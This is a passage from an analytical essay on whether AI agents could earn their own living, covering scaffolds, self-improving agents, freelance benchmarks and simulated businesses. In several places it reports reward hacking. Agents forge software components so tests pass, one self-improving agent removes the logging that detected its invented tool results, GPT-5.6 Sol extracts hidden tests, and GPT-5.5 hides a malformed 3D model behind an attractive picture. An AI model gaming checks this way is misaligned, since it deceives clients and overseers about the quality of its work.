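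On this scale, perfect and free checks on eight equal parts of a job equal 12 months of progress, because they make a five-hour horizon as useful for that job as a 40-hour one. Measured gains on coding tasks are smaller. Under the constant-risk formula, Lewis's improvement from 25% to 43% is equivalent to a horizon 1.6 times as long, or nearly three months of progress. With κ at 0.7, it equals about four months. The eight-point difference in Vats and Golev's study equals between one and two months, if it isn't just noise. These conversions are rough because each set contains tasks of different lengths.

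Subtracting all of those months from a scaling forecast would be a mistake, because past trends already include progress in scaffolds as well as models. METR has used different scaffolds over the years, including Triframe, which it originally developed for OpenAI's o1-preview model. It measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and preliminary tests suggest that each model did better with that scaffold than with the other.

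Suppose horizons grew eightfold last year, with better models contributing a factor of four and better scaffolds a factor of two. A forecast of another eightfold increase already includes a factor of two from scaffolds. Multiplying by two again for next year's scaffolds counts that gain twice and makes the predicted date four months too early. If scaffolds instead contribute a factor of six, the forecast should be multiplied only by the extra factor of three, which brings the date forward by a little over six months.

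We don't know how much models and scaffolds each contributed to METR's time horizons. METR's null results suggest that recent scaffolds contributed little. That would make double counting a small problem, but it would also leave less reason to expect a large gain from a better scaffold. It may not be possible to separate the two contributions, because developers train models to work with particular scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost as much as 29 points in another.

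The checked-parts calculation can double count as well. METR's agents can already divide a task and run their own tests during an attempt, so the five-hour horizon includes any gain from doing so. Dividing the job into checked parts adds the full 12 months only if the new checks catch mistakes that the agent's own checks would have missed. A client who approves each stage could catch such mistakes, but a second copy of the same model often wouldn't.

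Even a good test suite is an imperfect independent check. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks, most of them because a correct solution could fail or an incorrect one could pass. Some agents also forged missing software components, so their work passed the tests in their own workspace but failed in a clean one. An agent that controls its own checks might do the same and deliver work that doesn't run on the client's computer.

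### A test of profit

The scaffold that scores higher on a benchmark can be less profitable. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at hard tasks with Claude Code and 36 with OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But each solved task cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode. At a price of 3 yuan per solved task, an agent would lose 1.28 yuan on each one with Claude Code and make 1.64 yuan with OpenCode.

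To measure how far a scaffold lowers the capability threshold, researchers would need to compare profit across a range of models. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, has a suitable design. It runs every model in every scaffold several times, which separates the effects of the model, the scaffold, particular combinations of the two, and chance. A market version would randomly assign similar paid jobs to each combination, at the same time and prices, without telling clients which combination did the work. The profit calculation would include failed attempts, checking, unsuccessful bids, refunds and any human help.

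The result would be the weakest model that breaks even with each scaffold. If the plain scaffold needs a model released in September and the better one needs only a model from May, the better scaffold has lowered the threshold by four months in that market. Researchers should adjust the scaffolds on one batch of jobs and test them on another, to avoid tuning them to the test. They should also repeat the test at lower prices, since rivals can adopt a good scaffold too, which could push prices down.

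Such a test would be expensive. Liu and Han calculate that about 445 tasks are enough to detect a five-point difference in success rate four times out of five, while 45 tasks are enough to detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Running 445 jobs twice for each combination of three models and three scaffolds would require about 8,000 attempts. At Agent A's cost of $30 per attempt, the model calls would cost roughly $240,000, though sales would recover some of it.

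Real businesses rarely change an agent's scaffold alone, which makes it hard to compare results before and after the change. When Anthropic redesigned an agent that ran a small shop, it upgraded the model and the tools together. The comparison is harder still if an agent rewrites its own scaffold, so researchers would need to test it both with its changes and with the original scaffold frozen.

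## Whether agents improve by learning from their own results

An agent that loses money today might make a profit next month with the same model if it learns from its mistakes. That would lower the capability threshold, because an engineer could start with an agent that isn't yet able to support itself. But learning costs money, and the agent has to improve before it runs out.

### Four feedback loops

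The quickest feedback loop corrects errors within a job. Agent A opens a landing page it has built, clicks the order button and sees that nothing happens. It reads the error message, which points to a misspelt name in the code, then fixes the name and clicks again. The cycle takes a minute and a few model calls. When the job ends, the agent loses what it learned unless the scaffold stores it.

An agent can carry lessons from one job to the next by keeping notes. When a client rejects a page and says the text is unreadable on a phone, Agent A writes "check the layout at phone width" in a file. The scaffold loads the file at the start of the next job, and the agent checks the layout. This costs little, but the agent has to wait for the client's reply, and the note is useless if the client rejected the page for a different reason.

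An agent can also rewrite its scaffold. Agent A reads the logs of ten rejected pages, notices that it often skips the phone check despite the note, and writes a tool that takes a screenshot at phone width before every delivery. It tests the new version on some old jobs, adopts it if the results improve, and restores the old version if clients start rejecting more pages. The check no longer depends on the model following a note, but the agent has to pay for the tests.

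Retraining changes the model itself. Agent A would need a model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are available to download. It would collect several hundred pages and the clients' verdicts on them, train a copy of the model to produce work like the accepted pages, and switch to the copy if it did better than the original. It would also have to check the copy's other skills, because training on new material can overwrite them.

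*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents learn from experience at work, describes lasting changes with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the scaffold retains (such as notes and skills), e is the latest experience, and U is the update method. An agent that rents its model can't change θ. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar scheme, but its second term covers the whole scaffold, including its tools and control logic. An agent can therefore rewrite the whole scaffold while θ stays fixed.

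### What a second try costs

The *Continual Learning Exam* measures how much correction during a job helps agents. It has 120 tasks from professional work, such as maintaining a chip design, and each task has five levels that an agent must pass in order. The benchmark's developers ran 17 combinations of model and scaffold twice, once with a single try at each level and once with feedback after a failure. The feedback told the agent which category of requirement it had missed, and the agent could then revise its work once, as it might if a client asked for changes.

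Sixteen of the 17 combinations passed more levels with feedback, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. The table gives four examples, with costs calculated from the reported totals.

| Agent | Levels passed (of 600), one try | With feedback | Cost per level passed, one try | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 253 | 286 | $1.62 | $2.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 162 | 241 | $1.36 | $2.10 |
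| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 167 | 199 | $0.44 | $0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw | 68 | 60 | $0.47 | $0.80 |

Feedback made Opus 5 more successful but less profitable. If clients paid $2 for each level it passed, it would make $95 without feedback and lose $149 with it. Terra would earn more with feedback, because its revisions were cheap. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and an agent that unlocks more levels also goes on to harder and perhaps more expensive work. Still, an agent can lose money by revising its work whenever a client complains.

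### What notes add

How much an agent's notes help depends on the kind of work. *Memory Tax* (2026) used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to test four methods of learning from past tasks. The agents built their memories on one set of tasks, then tried another set with the memories frozen. The comparison also included a simple method that looked up the most similar past tasks and gave the model the full records. Condensing long records into strategies could beat this simple method on web tasks, but several of the more elaborate methods did worse than it on tasks that involved using software tools.

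Some memory systems improve over hundreds of tasks, but with feedback that a business rarely gets. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), agents were told after each question whether their answer was right and what the correct answer was, whereas a client who rejects a landing page doesn't usually supply a finished version of what they wanted. A system called Hippocam fluctuated early on but was still improving as it worked through 300 medical diagnosis questions, and two rival systems also improved.

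A wrong note can damage every later job, so an agent should test its notes before using them. It could replay old tasks or try tasks it has set aside, but *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of resources and is often impossible once the environment has changed. For example, Agent A can't show last month's client a second page to find out whether a note would have saved the sale.

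### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of modified versions. In each cycle, it picks one, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. A separate model reads the log of a task that the chosen version failed and proposes one general improvement, which the chosen version then writes into its own code. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, and the system gives it more if it does well. Every version that can still edit code stays in the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

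After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. The base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. The agent had built a tool for editing part of a file, whereas the original could only overwrite the whole file. It had also built a routine that made several attempts and chose the best.

The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one version on 60 tasks cost about $350, or $5.83 per task. If the cost per task had stayed the same, the cost per solved task would have fallen from $29 to $12, and the search would have paid for itself after about 1,260 solved tasks. It would actually take more than that, because the better versions also cost more to run. An engineer could instead have used a free scaffold designed by people, which solved 51% of the same tasks with the same model.

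Much of the gain also came without the agent getting better at improving itself. When the original agent made all the changes, the best version reached 39% at a cost of about $10,000. When each new version replaced the last instead of joining the archive, the result was only 23%. Changes often made the agent worse. Only 51% of the new versions could still edit code, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. An agent that tested its changes on paying clients would lose money and reputation each time a change made it worse.

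Some of the improvements transferred to other models and tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. But a scaffold that evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 35.6% to 36.8%. An agent that has spent months adapting its scaffold to one model could lose most of the benefit when its host withdraws that model.

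In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for finding improvements. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the agent rewrite that procedure too. They ran their system five times on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and writing the reward functions that train a simulated robot. The median score on paper review rose from zero to 71%. But the original agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

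The agent's reviewing instructions grew from general advice about being rigorous into checklists and decision rules, though not steadily. One rewrite made the reviewer accept 94% of papers, with an accuracy of 52%, down from 61% two versions earlier. The agent recorded the mistake in a memory it had built for itself and wrote stricter criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents had become better at improving in general, by giving them 50 cycles to develop a grader for mathematics olympiad solutions. Agents from the older system, which the researchers had adapted by hand to the same two tasks, had a median improvement of zero. Agents from the new system reached 63%, almost entirely because of the part that writes improvements. The advantage had shrunk after 200 cycles of full self-improvement, when agents with this head start scored 64% and agents without it scored 61%, a difference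 that could be due to chance. So an agent can get better at improving itself, but there is no clear evidence yet that such gains keep compounding.

Other successors try to choose more carefully which version to build on. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by its whole line of descendants. The reason, according to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), is that a version's current score doesn't always match its potential for further improvement. In the 2025 experiment, always building on the top scorer reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench. A business that kept only its most profitable version could get stuck in the same way, but an agent with little money left may not be able to afford to keep the others.

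### Karpathy's autoresearch

Searches like these cost much less when each test is quick. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, let a coding agent work for two days on a 630-line program that trains a small language model. The agent repeatedly edited the code, trained the model for a fixed time and checked one score. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped. These changes cut the training time of a larger model by about 11%. Tobias Lütke, head of the shopping software company Shopify, reported a 19% gain on a company model after 37 experiments overnight.

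In Karpathy's experiment, the agent improved the training of a different, much smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show an agent retraining itself. Some critics saw it as a new version of AutoML, a family of methods that search automatically for better model designs. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which could write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

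Karpathy stated that the method works for any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute. For a self-supporting agent, this condition matters most. The agent can use the method to cut the number of tokens a standard page takes, since it can count tokens within minutes, but increasing sales this way is much harder.

### Why sales are a weak signal

One real trial of an agent-run business drew 11 visitors. If each visitor had a 10% chance of buying, the chance of no sales would be 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. At 95% confidence, no sales from 11 visitors is consistent with any purchase rate up to about 24%, so the agent can't tell whether its offer is very good or one that almost nobody would buy.

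If none of 300 visitors buys, the agent can conclude that the purchase rate is probably below about 1%. If it pays 50 cents per visitor for advertising and earns $40 from each sale, it needs a rate of 1.25% to break even, so it has good reason to drop the offer. But the test has cost $150, and the result doesn't show whether the price, the page or the product was at fault. With $50, Agent A could pay for only 100 visitors. Even if its offer had a purchase rate of 1.25%, it would have a 28% chance of spending all its money without making a sale.

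Choosing between two versions of a page takes even more visitors. If one version sells to 1% of visitors and the other to 2%, the agent must show each version to about 2,300 people, or 4,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 visitors a day, that takes 46 days. In Karpathy's run, one experiment in 35 produced a useful change. If one experiment in 35 also succeeded here, an agent testing its ideas one after another would need more than four years on average to find a useful change.

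Sales results also arrive late. A client may ask for a refund or leave a bad review weeks after delivery. By then the agent may have changed its instructions and price more than once, so it can't easily tell which version caused the problem.

An agent can learn from faster signals, such as clicks or replies. One client who explains what went wrong can be more useful than a hundred visitors who leave without comment. But an agent can improve a measure like clicks without improving its business, for example by writing misleading advertisements that attract people who never buy. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers asked agents to stop inventing tool results. One version got a perfect score by removing the logging used to detect invented results.

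How fast an agent learns also depends on its business. Agent A gets a verdict on every page it delivers, so it learns much faster than an agent that runs a shop and has to wait for strangers to visit.

### How much capital learning takes

A simple calculation shows how much money an agent needs while it learns. Suppose it starts by losing L dollars a day and the loss shrinks by d dollars every day. It breaks even after L/d days, and by then it has lost a total of about:

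L² / (2d)

A $15 loss that shrinks by 50 cents a day disappears after 30 days and uses up about $225.

These numbers fit Agent A if it starts with a 60% success rate. At $40 per accepted page and $30 per attempt, it loses an average of $6 per attempt, or $15 a day if it makes five attempts every two days. If its success rate rises by half a percentage point a day, the daily loss shrinks by 50 cents each day, and after 30 days the agent reaches the 75% it needs to break even. By then it has lost about $225. An agent that learns at this rate and can cover that loss can therefore start at 60% instead of 75%. The table applies the same calculation to other starting points.

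| Success rate at the start | Daily loss at the start | Days to break even | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $5 | 10 | $25 |
| 60% | $15 | 30 | $225 |
| 50% | $25 | 50 | $625 |
| 30% | $45 | 90 | $2,025 |

The capital an agent needs to reach break-even rises with the square of its starting daily loss, and is larger if it learns slowly. An agent that is slightly too weak can therefore learn to break even with little money, while a much weaker one needs a sponsor willing to cover its losses for a long time. With the $600 that OpenLife's agents started with, an agent losing $15 a day would have to improve by at least 19 cents a day and would take up to 80 days to break even.

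All these figures are averages, so they include no reserve for bad luck. Over the 75 attempts that Agent A makes in 30 days, luck would typically move its balance by about $160 in either direction. If it started with exactly $225, it would run out of money at least half the time. Starting with about $550 would get it through most unlucky runs.

The agent also has to pay to learn. If testing and note-keeping add $5 a day, its daily loss starts at $20 instead of $15. If it still improves by 50 cents a day, it needs $400 and 40 days to break even. The extra spending lowers the capital it needs only if it then improves by more than 89 cents a day. Competition can also raise the capital required by pushing prices down. Without the extra $5, the agent needed $225, but if falling prices add 20 cents to its daily loss each day, its net improvement drops to 30 cents a day and it needs $375. If they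 add 50 cents each day, it never breaks even.

No amount of capital is enough if the agent stops improving too early. If Agent A goes from 60% to 70% and then stops improving, it loses $5 a day for as long as someone funds it. This can easily happen, because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. A note can remind the model to do something it can already do, such as checking the phone layout, but it may not help with a design problem that the model gets wrong every time. The agent could still become profitable if it learned to decline such jobs or spend less on each attempt.

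An agent can also be too weak to start learning. In *Hyperagents*, the original agent's median improvement was zero after 50 cycles of trying to develop a mathematics grader. The same base model made large gains once it had a better procedure for improving itself, so the weakness was in the scaffold. An engineer could supply that procedure at the start, but someone has to pay for the search that finds it. A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's costs 440 times what Agent A has in its wallet, though one sponsor could spread that cost over thousands of agents.

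### Whether frozen models can keep learning

Today's models broadly lack continual learning in the sense that their weights usually stay fixed while an agent works, but an agent can still improve without changes to those weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with a fixed model. However, its search used thousands of scored attempts, and an agent at work gets far fewer and less reliable scores.

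The *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to ordinary work. Each agent worked through all 120 tasks in sequence with fixed weights and could carry its notes from one task to the next. With feedback, the median agent passed the first level of 62.5% of tasks and completed all five levels of 8.3%. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level would complete all five 9.5% of the time. So the typical agent did about as well on later levels as on the first, despite having more experience. The later levels have more requirements, so agents could have learned something without their pass rate rising.

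The benchmark doesn't show how much the notes helped, because no agent did the tasks without them. Its developers say a separate comparison, with the agent reset to its initial knowledge before each task, would show this. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that any agent's scores may rise because the tasks got easier or the host updated the model, and that only a comparison with a matched agent without the accumulated experience can rule this out.

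To test economic autonomy, the comparison between experienced and reset agents would have to run for months on paid jobs and measure profit after the cost of learning. Each group would need several agents, because one bad early note can affect everything an agent does afterwards. The researchers would also occasionally bring back old kinds of job to see whether the agents had forgotten how to do them.

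If experience raised the success rate from 60% to 70%, the researchers would need about 360 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if results within each agent's history are correlated. At Agent A's pace, one agent would take nearly five months to do that many. The most useful result would be the gap in daily profit between the groups and how fast it grows, since that growth is the part of d that comes from experience. An engineer can start with a weaker model and enough capital if the gap keeps growing until the experienced agents break even, but will need a better model, scaffold or market if the gap levels off while those agents are still losing money.

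## Whether agents can earn a living from freelance work

Freelance sites are an obvious place for an agent to look for income. Clients post jobs there every day, and the agent can learn from how they judge its finished work. To earn anything, though, the agent must find a suitable job, win it, complete it, get the client to accept the result and collect the money.

### Profit per bid

The expected profit from one bid combines all five steps:

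E[profit] = w × (q × a × r × P − C) − B

Here B is the cost of finding and bidding for a job, w is the chance of winning it, and C is the cost of attempting the work. The agent completes the job to a professional standard with probability q, and the client accepts work of that standard with probability a. P is the price, and r is the share the agent keeps after platform fees, refunds and unpaid bills.

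Suppose Agent A spends $1 on each bid and wins one in five. It completes 90% of its pages to standard, clients accept 95% of those, and it keeps 90% of the $40 price. Each job it wins then brings in an average of $30.78, which is 78 cents more than the $30 it spends on the attempt. That averages 16 cents per bid, so after paying $1 to bid, the agent loses an average of 84 cents per bid. It would have to charge about $45.50 a page to break even.

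A better model raises *q* and may lower *C*. It has less effect on *w* and *r*, which depend mostly on clients and platforms. Freelance-work benchmarks measure *q* combined with a rough proxy for *a*.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the large freelance marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They added a few projects from elsewhere, then filtered and cleaned the collection. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, and game development.

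The index excludes work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or waiting weeks for results, which is some of the hardest freelance work for an agent. It also excludes content writing, which is some of the easiest, because AI systems could already do many of those projects.

The average project paid $632.60 and took a professional 28.9 hours. The medians were lower, at $200 and 11.5 hours, because a few very large projects raise the averages. The freelancers reported these figures themselves.

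Each agent received the brief, the files and an instruction not to ask questions. Three evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, and the researchers rechecked every success.

At launch in October 2025, Manus, a commercial product, had the highest pass rate of any agent, at 2.5%, or six out of 240 projects. Evaluators judged 46% of all the agents' deliverables to be poor quality and 36% incomplete. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

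Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. With only 240 projects, sampling error alone means Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. Agents built on newer models would probably do better.

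### What an attempt can cost

If an agent's work passes 15.8% of the time and the average project pays $632.60, each attempt earns $100 on average. That is the most the agent could spend per attempt and still break even, provided it paid nothing to find clients and kept the whole price. The table shows the same calculation for other agents and for jobs at the median price.

| Agent | Projects passed | Most it could spend at the mean price | At the median price | Budget cap in the test |
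|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | $16 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |

The Center for AI Safety set the caps so that most projects would finish below them. Fable 5 would break even at an average cost of $100 a project. It would make $40 on each attempt if it spent an average of $60, and lose $20 if it spent $120. A 10% platform fee would lower the break-even cost to $90. If the agent also paid $1 a bid and won one bid in 20, the break-even cost would fall to $70.

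The calculation also assumes that the projects an agent gets right pay as much as the rest. At launch they paid less, averaging about $230 each for the six main agents. If the same were true of Fable 5, it could spend only about $36 per attempt.

These projects paid about $22 per hour of human work, far less than the $150 an hour in the earlier cost calculation for long jobs. But the agents also cost less than that calculation assumed. At the assumed $17.60 per human hour, computing for an average project would cost $509, and an agent would have to succeed on 80% of projects to break even. If Fable 5 spent its whole $150 budget on every project, it would have to succeed on only 24%.

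A very low success rate can look profitable. At launch, the average cost of generating a deliverable was $2.34 across all agents. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720, or about $7 per attempt. If its costs were near the average, Manus would have earned about three times what it spent while failing 39 out of 40 clients. No real seller could continue like that, because bad reviews would soon stop it winning work and, at one win in 20 bids, bidding alone would cost more than the agent earned.

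Nobody paid Manus the $1,720 that the researchers call "dollars earned", and it didn't find a client, win a job or pay its own costs. Qu and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the index as showing agents completing freelance projects on Upwork, because the agents worked on copies of finished projects.

In some ways, though, the test is stricter than a real job. A client who pays half the usual price may accept work that isn't as good as a professional's, and many clients allow a round of changes. Both would raise the acceptance rate, but the discount lowers P and the revisions raise C.

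### SWE-Lancer and GDPval

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in early 2025, tests models on nearly 1,500 software tasks from Upwork, for which freelancers had received a total of $1 million. In some tasks, a model fixes a bug or adds a feature, and automated tests check the result. In the others, it chooses between freelancers' proposals and passes if it picks the one the original manager chose. The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed tasks worth about $400,000. Coding agents have improved greatly since, so that figure is useful only as a baseline.

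Automated tests are cheaper than evaluators but easier to cheat. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks, the model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold.

GDPval, also from OpenAI in 2025, tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as near human parity on tasks such as writing, web search and administration, but in their own tests, agents passed at most 2.5% of freelance projects. These projects took people more than twice as long on average as the tasks in earlier benchmarks and involved many more kinds of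 file.

| Step | Remote Labor Index | SWE-Lancer | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a job | No | No | No |
| Win it | No | No | No |
| Complete it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have it accepted | Evaluators stand in for the client | Tests or the manager's past choice | Experts compare the work |
| Get paid | Past prices only | Past prices only | No |

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents benchmarks. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital job.

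A more recent paper, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), tested models on messier tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65% against lists of requirements. These scores don't translate directly into earnings, because a landing page that meets two-thirds of its requirements may be worth nothing to a client. Mazeika and colleagues stopped using such lists because work could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards.

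### Taking only the easy jobs

An agent looking for work can choose which projects to attempt instead of taking a representative sample. When the Remote Labor Index launched, agents' successes on it were concentrated in a few kinds of work, including audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts.

Suppose every job pays $200 and every attempt costs $50. An agent whose work passes 15.8% of the time loses $18.40 per attempt. Now suppose the overall pass rate is the same, but the agent passes 40% of the time on one kind of job, which makes up 30% of the total, and 5.4% of the time on the rest. The last column adds $28.50 for a person to check the work before delivery, based on the evaluators' average of 11.4 minutes and the earlier rate of $150 an hour.

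| Jobs taken | Success rate | Profit per attempt, free check | Profit per attempt, human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.8% | −$18.40 | −$46.90 |
| Easy only | 40% | $30 | $1.50 |
| Hard only | 5.4% | −$39.10 | −$67.60 |

The agent can go from a loss to a profit with the same model by turning down seven jobs in ten. A final check adds to the cost but protects the agent's reputation. If a program can do the check for almost nothing, the agent keeps nearly all of the $30.

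The agent must also recognise easy jobs before it bids. If four in ten of the jobs it selects turn out to be hard, its profit falls from $30 to about $2, even if checks are free.

Much of this work can't yet be checked cheaply. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, and calibrated it on older models. With newer models, the judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people passed 6.3%. If GPT-5.5 delivered every project the judge passed, at least 65% of the deliveries would be unacceptable. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client might pay after seeing the picture, then demand a refund after opening the model.

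The easiest jobs are also disappearing, because clients can use the same models themselves. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese news report, Upwork's management acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level postings fell 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% in a year, but average income per contract fell 13%. The same cut to the $200 price of an easy job would reduce the agent's profit from $30 to about $20. With a human check, the agent would lose $9.

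Larger projects may offer more money. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related IT and networking projects called for expert-level experience, which a new agent can't show.

An unknown seller's chances of winning work may have improved slightly. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. After ChatGPT's release, education, job history, ratings and other signs of skill became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the categories most exposed to AI. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand shifted towards cheaper sellers. An agent without a record could benefit, but only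 by charging less, and a good record kept most of its value.

### Time horizons and accepted work

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in roughly eight months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow fourfold in that time. Better models seem to produce acceptable work more often, but the two measures haven't risen at the same rate. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12, but their scores on Scale AI's public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, were 3.75% and 4.17%, a difference of one project.

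Some of the later rise came from changes in the test. At launch, agents could spend at most $30 a project. Fable 5 had a budget of $150, up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent, the critic, reviewed each deliverable and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this loop especially useful, but its scores don't show how much the critic contributed apart from the model or the budget.

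The launch results include one direct comparison of scaffolds. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects with OpenHands, which works through typed commands, and on 0.8% with a scaffold that let it operate a desktop. The difference is four projects against two, which could easily be chance.

The more important discrepancy is that success rates on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased, the Center for AI Safety found. Time horizons are based on the assumption that agents fail more often on work that takes people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, yet they fail at jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

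This weakens the argument that agents must master longer tasks before they can take better-paid jobs. Longer projects on the index usually paid more. If the success rate stays at 15.8%, an agent can spend $316 per attempt on $2,000 projects and break even on average, but only $32 on $200 ones. It would need more cash in reserve, though, because an agent with that success rate has an 18% chance of failing ten projects in a row, which would cost it $1,000 at $100 per attempt.

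Evidence from other work also suggests that benchmark trends are a poor guide to the pace of progress. Naam finds that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in real research grew much more slowly than METR's trend. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performs text-based tasks. They found that performance improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps within narrow groups of tasks. If freelance work follows the same pattern, agents will gradually become acceptable at many kinds of job, giving clients time to start doing those jobs themselves with AI.

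### A test with real clients

These results don't show how often clients pay agents. Individual agents have tried bounties and gigs with real money, but a decisive test would need many agents. Each would start with the same sum and bid on a live marketplace that allows agents, and clients would know they were dealing with software. The researchers would record every term in the formula, from the cost of each bid to refunds months later.

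To measure the value of selecting jobs, the researchers would have some agents bid on anything and others only on jobs they expected to do well. As in the profit test proposed for scaffolds, they would also vary the model and the scaffold separately and count any human help as a cost. If agents rarely won jobs, better models alone would help little. If they won jobs but clients rejected the work, better models or checks could solve the problem.

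The test would have to be large because freelance income is uneven. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of its $200 jobs and averages $10 in profit per job after all costs. Researchers would need about 750 jobs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that profit from zero. If the agent won one in five bids, it would have to bid about 3,750 times.

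## What happened when agents ran businesses

An agent that runs its own business can choose what to sell and at what price instead of having to win bids, but it usually has to pay for stock, a website or advertising before anyone buys. Researchers have tried this in simulations, where the best agents make large profits, and with real money, where most have made losses.

### A year with a simulated vending machine

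Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well a model can run a vending machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs is a San Francisco company that puts agents in charge of businesses to see what they can handle. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. How much the simulated customers buy depends on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The run ends early if the agent misses the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

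Some suppliers try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices or switching to a worse deal after it shows interest. Even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent therefore has to keep noticing problems and finding alternatives over thousands of steps, which requires the kind of reliability that agents lack, according to the first view.

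The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The best agents used their tools at a steady rate all year and got good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page that tracks the scores, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, about four times Astra's balance.

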